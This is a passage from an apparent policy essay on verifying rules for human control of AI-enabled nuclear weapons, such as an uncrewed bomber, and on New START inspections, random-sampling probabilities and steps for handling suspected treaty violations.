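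A lock that someone has to turn by hand is better evidence, but it suits places where people are present. Kimball's proposal to keep AI systems physically disconnected from launch authority applies the same idea to command centres. If the early-warning computer has no cable or radio link to the launch equipment, a person has to pass the information on. Inspectors could in principle trace the cables in a room, but they would need access to some of the most secret rooms in either country, and they could not rule out a connection somewhere else. The separation also does not stop the person from approving bad advice.

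Demonstrations are most useful for showing that a system can do something, so a recall rule is easier to demonstrate than a decision or targeting rule. If an uncrewed bomber turns for home on command, foreign observers can see that it has a recall function. They learn less from watching it hold a dummy bomb when no order is given, because this shows only what it did on that occasion, with the software it was running that day. Recall demonstrations also have limits. Twenty successful recalls out of 20 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, and enemy jamming could make recall much less reliable in wartime.

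A hash could show whether the bomber's software had changed since a demonstration. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard mathematical function calculates from a file of any size. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and if the function is well designed, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The owner could give the other side the hash without sharing the software itself. At later inspections, a device would recalculate the hash on an aircraft that inspectors had picked at random.

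A matching hash proves that two files are the same, but does not show what the program does. If the original contained a hidden wartime mode, so does the matching copy. Inspectors might also be shown the approved file while the aircraft runs another, or the aircraft might have an undisclosed second computer. The device that took the reading would raise the same problem of trust as an information barrier for warheads. Routine updates would change the hash. Keeping the part that authorises weapon release on a small separate computer, with software that rarely changes, would make this method more practical.

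The ground station and the aircraft could each log every order, with the time and a digital signature. If each entry included the hash of the one before, altering or deleting an old entry would leave a mismatch that inspectors could detect. They could compare selected entries after an exercise or an accident, such as a drone straying across a border after losing its link. But a signature proves only that someone or something had the signing key. Logs can also be incomplete, and because they record what happened rather than what could happen, they would offer little reassurance before a war, when the order that mattered had not yet been given.

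The least intrusive option is for governments to explain their procedures to one another. They could state who may authorise an attack, which jobs AI does in early warning and planning, and what an uncrewed vehicle does if it loses contact. Kimball proposes regular reports to a standing group of government experts, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends technical talks on automated "firebreaks", barriers that stop software from leading to nuclear use without human approval. Explanations alone prove nothing, but intelligence agencies can compare them with exercises, contracts and intercepted messages, which makes a later contradiction easier to recognise. However, disclosing how long human approval takes could help an enemy plan an attack that arrives sooner.

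Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal arms control on AI, since countries are still working out how they want to use it. They see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) offers some historical support for starting this way. All the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

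Baker's more ambitious proposal would work less well for a rule on human control. It would use mechanisms built into specialised chips to check rules on training large AI models. Such training takes thousands of these chips, in places that inspectors could find, but a program that releases a weapon might run on one ordinary computer inside an aircraft. Counting chips in data centres could help enforce a limit on large military models, but it would not show whether a bomber can release a weapon without human permission.

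### One uncrewed bomber under all three rules

Suppose a country has an uncrewed bomber that can fly for 30 hours carrying two nuclear cruise missiles. Officers on the ground communicate with it by satellite. Each missile has a coded lock, and the country promises to keep the codes off the aircraft. No country has such a bomber, but an air force that wanted one would probably build something close to this.

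The bomber takes off during a crisis. Under the decision rule, taking off does not yet count as a decision to use a nuclear weapon, because the bomber can come back. Twelve hours later it loses its satellite link. It is allowed to circle for a while and try to reconnect, but then it must return to base. It must not treat the silence as evidence that an attack has destroyed the capital. If the link returns and the president orders a strike on a particular air base, officers send the order and the codes, and the bomber may then carry out the strike.

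Observers could watch an unarmed version of this flight and see the bomber return after the owner switched off the link. Inspectors could confirm that the lock on a dummy missile needed a code. Neither check would show that the real aircraft had no copy of the code, or that a person rather than a program in the command centre had sent the order. The physical lock is still worth having because, if the codes really are on the ground, a fault in the bomber's software cannot by itself arm the missiles, which protects the owner as much as anyone else.

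The recall rule applies until the bomber launches its missiles. If the president changes his mind an hour after ordering the strike, officers can cancel it, provided the link works and the bomber has not yet launched. After launch, nobody can recall the missiles, which is also true of missiles launched from a B-52. A rule that required recall all the way to the target would therefore ban the missiles on both aircraft. The eight-hour wording avoids this by covering the bomber but not the missiles it has released.

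Now suppose that the bomber is on its way to the air base when its camera shows that the enemy's aircraft have moved to another airfield 60 kilometres away. The onboard software recognises them and works out a new route. Under the targeting rule, the bomber may send the picture to the ground and propose the change, which an officer with the necessary authority may approve. If jamming prevents a reply, the bomber must not attack the second airfield, but it may turn back or, if its orders allow, carry on to the original target.

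Inspectors would have the most trouble with this last case. The lawful and unlawful bombers have the same camera, recognition software and route-planning ability, and differ only in what the software does when it gets no answer. A demonstration with the link switched off would show the right behaviour if the owner had loaded the right version, and a matching hash would show that the version had not changed, but neither would rule out a hidden wartime mode.

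| Rule | Best available evidence | What would remain unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Coded lock; return to base after losing the link | That a person sends the order and no code is on board |
| Recall | Repeated recall flights before observers | That recall works under jamming or attack |
| Targeting | Demonstration without a link; matching software hash | That no hidden mode lets the bomber change targets |

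The owner could avoid much of this uncertainty by promising not to fly the bomber with nuclear weapons aboard in peacetime. Inspectors could then check what the bomber carried and would not need to know what its software could do. The promise would help least in a serious crisis, when the owner might load the missiles after the inspectors had left.

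## Judging whether the checks are good enough

No practical set of inspections, satellites and software tests would catch every violation, so each government has to decide how much undetected cheating it can accept. The United States uses a standard called "effective verification". New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes an explanation of it that Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, gave during the INF talks of the 1980s. He said that if the other side broke the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States had to be able to detect the violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

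The checks can meet this standard even if they miss violations too small to matter, but they fail it if a country gains the advantage it wanted from cheating before satellites spot the violation.

People mostly disagree about which violations are "significant". Allan Krass, writing for SIPRI in 1985, observed that arguments about verification are often really about military doctrine. People who think a few more warheads make no difference when each side has thousands will accept modest checks, while those who see value in even a slight superiority, or the appearance of one, want much stricter checks. Krass concluded that a verification system was workable only if it aimed to catch militarily significant violations in time for a response.

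American law requires the State Department to formally assess whether an arms control agreement can be verified. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) advises officials to admit when effective verification is not possible, and adds that the United States can still pursue the agreement if it judges that doing so is in its interest.

### Extra torpedoes, hidden drones and changed software

Suppose Russia declares 12 Poseidons and hides four more. Those four would add about 0.2 per cent to its deployed strategic warheads. Russia would also have no way to launch them, because *Belgorod* and *Khabarovsk* have only 12 tubes between them. According to Grey Dynamics, *Belgorod* is the only carrier in service, and the target for commissioning *Khabarovsk* is the end of 2026. Russia would need 17 submarines to put 100 torpedoes to sea at once, and the United States would see them being built by satellite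 years in advance. The checks are therefore good enough for Poseidon, unless Russia perfects a launcher that sits on the seabed.

General Gregory Guillot, head of US Northern Command, testified in 2025 that Russia's novel weapons, if fielded, "will severely challenge" American efforts to detect and identify an attack (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). This is a reason to worry about even small numbers, but it applies as much to the first declared torpedo as to the sixteenth. It therefore supports a low ceiling or a ban, and does not show that four hidden spares would add much danger.

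Checks for hidden nuclear drones are harder to judge because whether they are good enough depends on who is at risk. Washington could miss twenty drones and still call its verification effective, but a country within their range could not. Crews could load the drones in hours, and the first clear evidence might be an explosion, so that country would have to take precautions beforehand, such as improving its air defences. A force of several hundred nuclear drones would be easier to discover because it would need guarded storage and many trained people.

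A secret software change fails the standard most clearly, because inspectors would probably never find it. Nitze's definition also fits this case badly. It assumes that cheating brings an advantage that a response can take away, but a country that let software order a launch would mainly increase the risk of an accidental war. The Foreign Service Journal recommends adopting the rule and admitting that nobody can verify it, which is the honest course.

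| Violation | Military effect | Likely warning | Effective verification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four extra Poseidons | Very small | Years before Russia could deploy many more | Yes, if they need a submarine |
| Twenty hidden nuclear drones | Small for the United States, possibly large for a neighbour | Perhaps none | Yes for the United States, no for the neighbour |
| Secret software change | No extra weapons, but a higher risk of accidental war | Probably none | No |

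### Inspecting ten vehicles out of 60

Suppose an air base has 60 drones that their owner declares non-nuclear, and five of them secretly carry warheads. Inspectors choose ten at random and test them with a perfect detector. The easiest way to work out their chances is to find the probability that all five armed drones escape. The first is outside the sample with probability 50/60, because 50 of the 60 places are uninspected. If it escapes, 49 uninspected places remain among 59, and so on:

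50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58 × 47/57 × 46/56 ≈ 0.39

The inspectors therefore have about a 61 per cent chance of finding at least one armed drone. If they inspect twenty, the probability of missing all five is

40/60 × 39/59 × 38/58 × 37/57 × 36/56 ≈ 0.12

and their chance of success rises to about 88 per cent. They would have to inspect 27 drones to pass 95 per cent.

Random inspection is much better at catching large violations than small ones. If only one drone were nuclear-armed, ten inspections would have a one-in-six chance of finding it. Random inspection therefore fits Nitze's standard fairly well, provided that one nuclear drone really is insignificant.

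Real detectors sometimes miss a warhead. Inspectors can calculate their chance of missing every armed drone by multiplying the probability of each possible number of armed drones in the sample by the chance that the detector misses all of them, then adding up the results. With ten inspections, a detector that recognises a warhead 80 per cent of the time reduces the chance of finding at least one armed drone from 61 to 52 per cent. Detectors can also raise false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags one conventional drone in 100, an owner who has hidden nothing still has an 18 per cent chance of at least one alarm when inspectors test twenty.

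Advance warning can weaken inspections more than a poor detector does. If ground crews used the hour's warning that New START allowed to unload three of the five drones, ten inspections would succeed only 31 per cent of the time. If they unloaded all five, the inspectors could test every drone on the base and find nothing.

| Situation | Chance of detection, ten inspected | Twenty inspected |
|---|---|---|
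| Five armed drones, perfect detector | 61% | 88% |
| Detector recognises 80% of warheads | 52% | 80% |
| Detector recognises 50% of warheads | 36% | 60% |
| Perfect detector, but crews unload three drones first | 31% | 56% |
| Crews unload all five, or keep them at an undeclared site | 0% | 0% |

This method cannot detect drones at an undeclared site, because inspectors sample only those at the declared base. Detecting them would require both intelligence about the site and a right to visit it. A clean result at the declared base could even make matters worse by creating false confidence.

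Repeated visits help if the owner leaves the warheads where they are. Three separate inspections of ten drones would have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one warhead. But if the visits are four months apart, the third might come too late for a response.

New START's own inspections had similar limits. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), they let Americans check the warheads on up to ten Russian missiles a year. In a force of 500 missiles, roughly the size of Russia's, ten random checks would have about a 65 per cent chance of exposing extra warheads if 50 missiles carried them, but only a 10 per cent chance if five did. As the State Department points out, the risk of exposure could still deter Russia from making a false declaration. Even a small violation would carry a one-in-ten chance of a major scandal, in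 return for a modest gain.

### New START after the inspections stopped

The two governments halted inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. In the second half of 2022 the United States tried to restart them and Russia refused, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that this refusal violated the treaty. But it thought Russia had probably been under the 1,550-warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier in the year had not been militarily significant, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

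Putin announced the suspension in February. Russia gave formal notice on 28 February and stopped sending notifications the same day. The United States proposed an emergency meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which Russia rejected. On 14 March the United States told Moscow that the suspension was legally invalid. It then withheld its March data update and, from 1 June, its notifications, calling both steps lawful countermeasures. It also denied Russia inspections of American bases. The countermeasures ended Russia's one-sided access to information but did not bring Russia back into compliance.

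The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* warned that without monitoring, one side might suspect the other of adding warheads and withdraw from the treaty. Neither side withdrew, but American suspicion grew. Russia's last declaration gave 1,549 deployed warheads on 1 September 2022, so two more would have put it over the limit. The State Department suspected a slight excess in 2024, and in its next report, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, it thought Russia had "likely exceeded" the limit towards the end of 2025. In both years it had high confidence that there was no large-scale activity above the limits, and it did not find that Russia's violations threatened American national security.

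Russia was so close to the limit that the return of a missile with several warheads from maintenance could have put it slightly over, without any deliberate build-up. The notifications that Russia had stopped sending would have helped the Americans distinguish such an excess from a deliberate one. In December 2024 Russia repeated its promise to respect the limits but would not discuss the American concerns.

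Kristensen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that Russia "appears to remain below the limits". They work from public sources, without the classified information behind the American assessment, so the State Department is probably more reliable on whether Russia has slightly exceeded the limits. Kristensen and colleagues also warn that confidence in outside estimates will decrease over time without new data exchanges.

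According to the Federation of American Scientists, the assessment that Russia might briefly have gone over the limit was based on national technical means alone. That suggests American intelligence can estimate Russia's warhead total quite closely without inspectors, though nobody outside the government can check how closely. The State Department conceded that even inspections and data updates would have left some uncertainty about the number. But for this estimate, American analysts could build on years of earlier inspections and declarations, and they have no such record for Poseidon or Burevestnik.

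### Are unverified limits worth keeping?

Putin's 2025 offer to keep the central limits for a year without monitoring made this a practical choice. Kristensen and colleagues report that, after the treaty expired, a State Department official said Washington had rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal".

In *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?* (2026), Greg Weaver, a former nuclear policy adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, makes the fullest case against extending the limits. He counts nine arms control agreements or commitments that the United States has formally found Russia to have violated under Putin. He argues that extending the limits without restoring inspections would reward Russia for stopping them and encourage more cheating. He also quotes Gottemoeller's 2010 warning that American knowledge of Russian forces would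 erode without the treaty, and reasons that if she was right, it has been eroding since 2022.

Weaver also objects to what the limits leave out. He writes that the United States used Article V to ask whether Poseidon and Burevestnik should count, and that Russia refused to discuss including them. An extension would have restricted American forces while Russia kept adding weapons outside the limits. He would have accepted a one-year extension only if Russia restored all the verification measures and agreed to count both weapons once deployed, along with the Tu-22M3 bombers that can launch Kinzhal.

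Finally, Weaver expects the United States to need more warheads than New START allowed because it will have to deter China as well as Russia. He wants the navy to reopen four missile tubes on each Ohio-class submarine and the air force to start adding warheads to its ICBMs. Even perfect inspections in Russia would not answer this argument, so part of the dispute is about how many weapons the United States needs, much as Krass would have predicted.

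In *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (2026), Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, thinks Russia has probably secretly added warheads to some or all of its strategic forces, given that no American has inspected them since March 2020. He also doubts that the full inspection system was adequate. He cites Senator Christopher Bond, then vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, who said in 2010 that the United States could not "reliably verify" the 1,550-warhead limit.

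The gap in inspections gave Russia an opportunity, but it is not evidence that Russia took it on a large scale. The State Department was highly confident in two successive years that nothing of the kind had happened, which is hard to reconcile with Schneider's claim. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that changing the warheads on all of Russia's ICBMs could take several years, and that fully loading its submarines could take months. Russia has had the time, but would have had to do much of the work without American intelligence noticing. Bond's point is sounder. Ten missile checks a year could not establish an exact total, but effective verification did not require one.

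Gottemoeller replies that the limits kept much of their value without inspections, because American satellites and other sensors could still confirm that Russia was keeping to the numbers. Her claim about the numbers was a little too strong, given what the State Department reported about late 2025. She thinks predictable Russian forces make deterrence more stable and spare the United States unnecessary spending on nuclear weapons. She also values each side's right under a treaty to demand explanations, which Putin's offer did not include.

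Jennifer Knox's more persuasive point in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* (2026) is that an extension would have kept Russia from adding warheads quickly. She estimates that the United States would need about six months to load its reserve warheads on its whole submarine fleet, and that Russia could work to a similar timetable. Once either country started, she argues, the other would feel pressure to follow.

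Preparing more weapons for bombers is the fastest way to expand a nuclear force, and an informal extension would not have prevented it because New START's rule for counting bomber weapons is lenient. The extension would mainly have limited warheads on submarines and ICBMs, which take long enough to load that intelligence agencies would have some time to notice a large increase.

At the hearing where Gottemoeller testified, Timothy Morrison, a former Trump administration official, asked what happens after detection, a question he took from the strategist Fred Iklé. Morrison argued that only the threat of a compelling response makes countries comply, and that the United States now produces warheads too slowly to threaten one. In the early 1950s, a new US factory for plutonium bomb cores made its first core less than two years after construction began. The current programme did not have its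 first core for the stockpile until October 2024. Slow production is a serious problem in a long arms race, but less so in the first year or two, because the United States could respond with warheads it already has in reserve.

Admiral Charles Richard, a former head of US Strategic Command, opposed an extension unless verification resumed. But he also said verification's value in reducing uncertainty was "very minor" compared with the problem of Russian and Chinese weapons that no treaty limits. Better inspections alone would not have made the old limits attractive to him or to Weaver.

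For a year or two, an unverified limit on missile warheads probably meets Nitze's standard, because the United States would probably notice a large increase and could respond. The case gets weaker every year as the inspection data go out of date. It was never as strong for Poseidon and Burevestnik, so Weaver was right to want inspections for them. But there are few of these systems, so the weaker case for them is a poor reason to give up a limit on everything else.

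### From a suspicious picture to withdrawal

In a paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, Ifft separates the technical question of whether illegal activity can be detected from the largely political questions of who decides that it is illegal and what the response should be. An agreement can settle much of the political procedure in advance. Suppose an American satellite photographs a 24-metre container on a pier in Kamchatka, and Russia has not announced that it is moving a Poseidon. The two governments could proceed as follows.

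1. **Check the evidence.** American analysts look for an innocent explanation, such as a training dummy or a late notification, and compare the picture with one from another satellite.
2. **Ask in private.** Washington sends a question through a joint commission, and Moscow has ten days to answer. Either side can call a special meeting within 30 days. Because Russia rejected such a meeting in 2023, the agreement should make refusal a violation in its own right.
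3. **Let the other side clear it up.** Russia opens the container while a satellite passes overhead, or lets inspectors read the torpedo's identifier. If the container holds a dummy, the matter ends here.
4. **Decide what happened and whether it matters.** Each government judges for itself, and should keep the legal finding separate from the military one, as the State Department did with New START. In a report that Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* quotes, the department promised to tell two Senate committees immediately of any sign that Russia was breaking out of the limits.
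5. **Respond in a way that is easy to reverse.** The United States could withhold similar information about its own forces and state exactly what Russia must do to get it back.
6. **Cancel the advantage.** If the violation is militarily significant, the United States could exceed its own limit by a matching amount until Russia returns to compliance. It would need to have the reserve weapons ready beforehand.
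7. **Withdraw.** This should come last. The United States spent about five years trying to bring Russia back into compliance with the INF Treaty before leaving it. Withdrawal would also free Russia from every other limit in the agreement, so one unexplained torpedo would not be a good enough reason for it.
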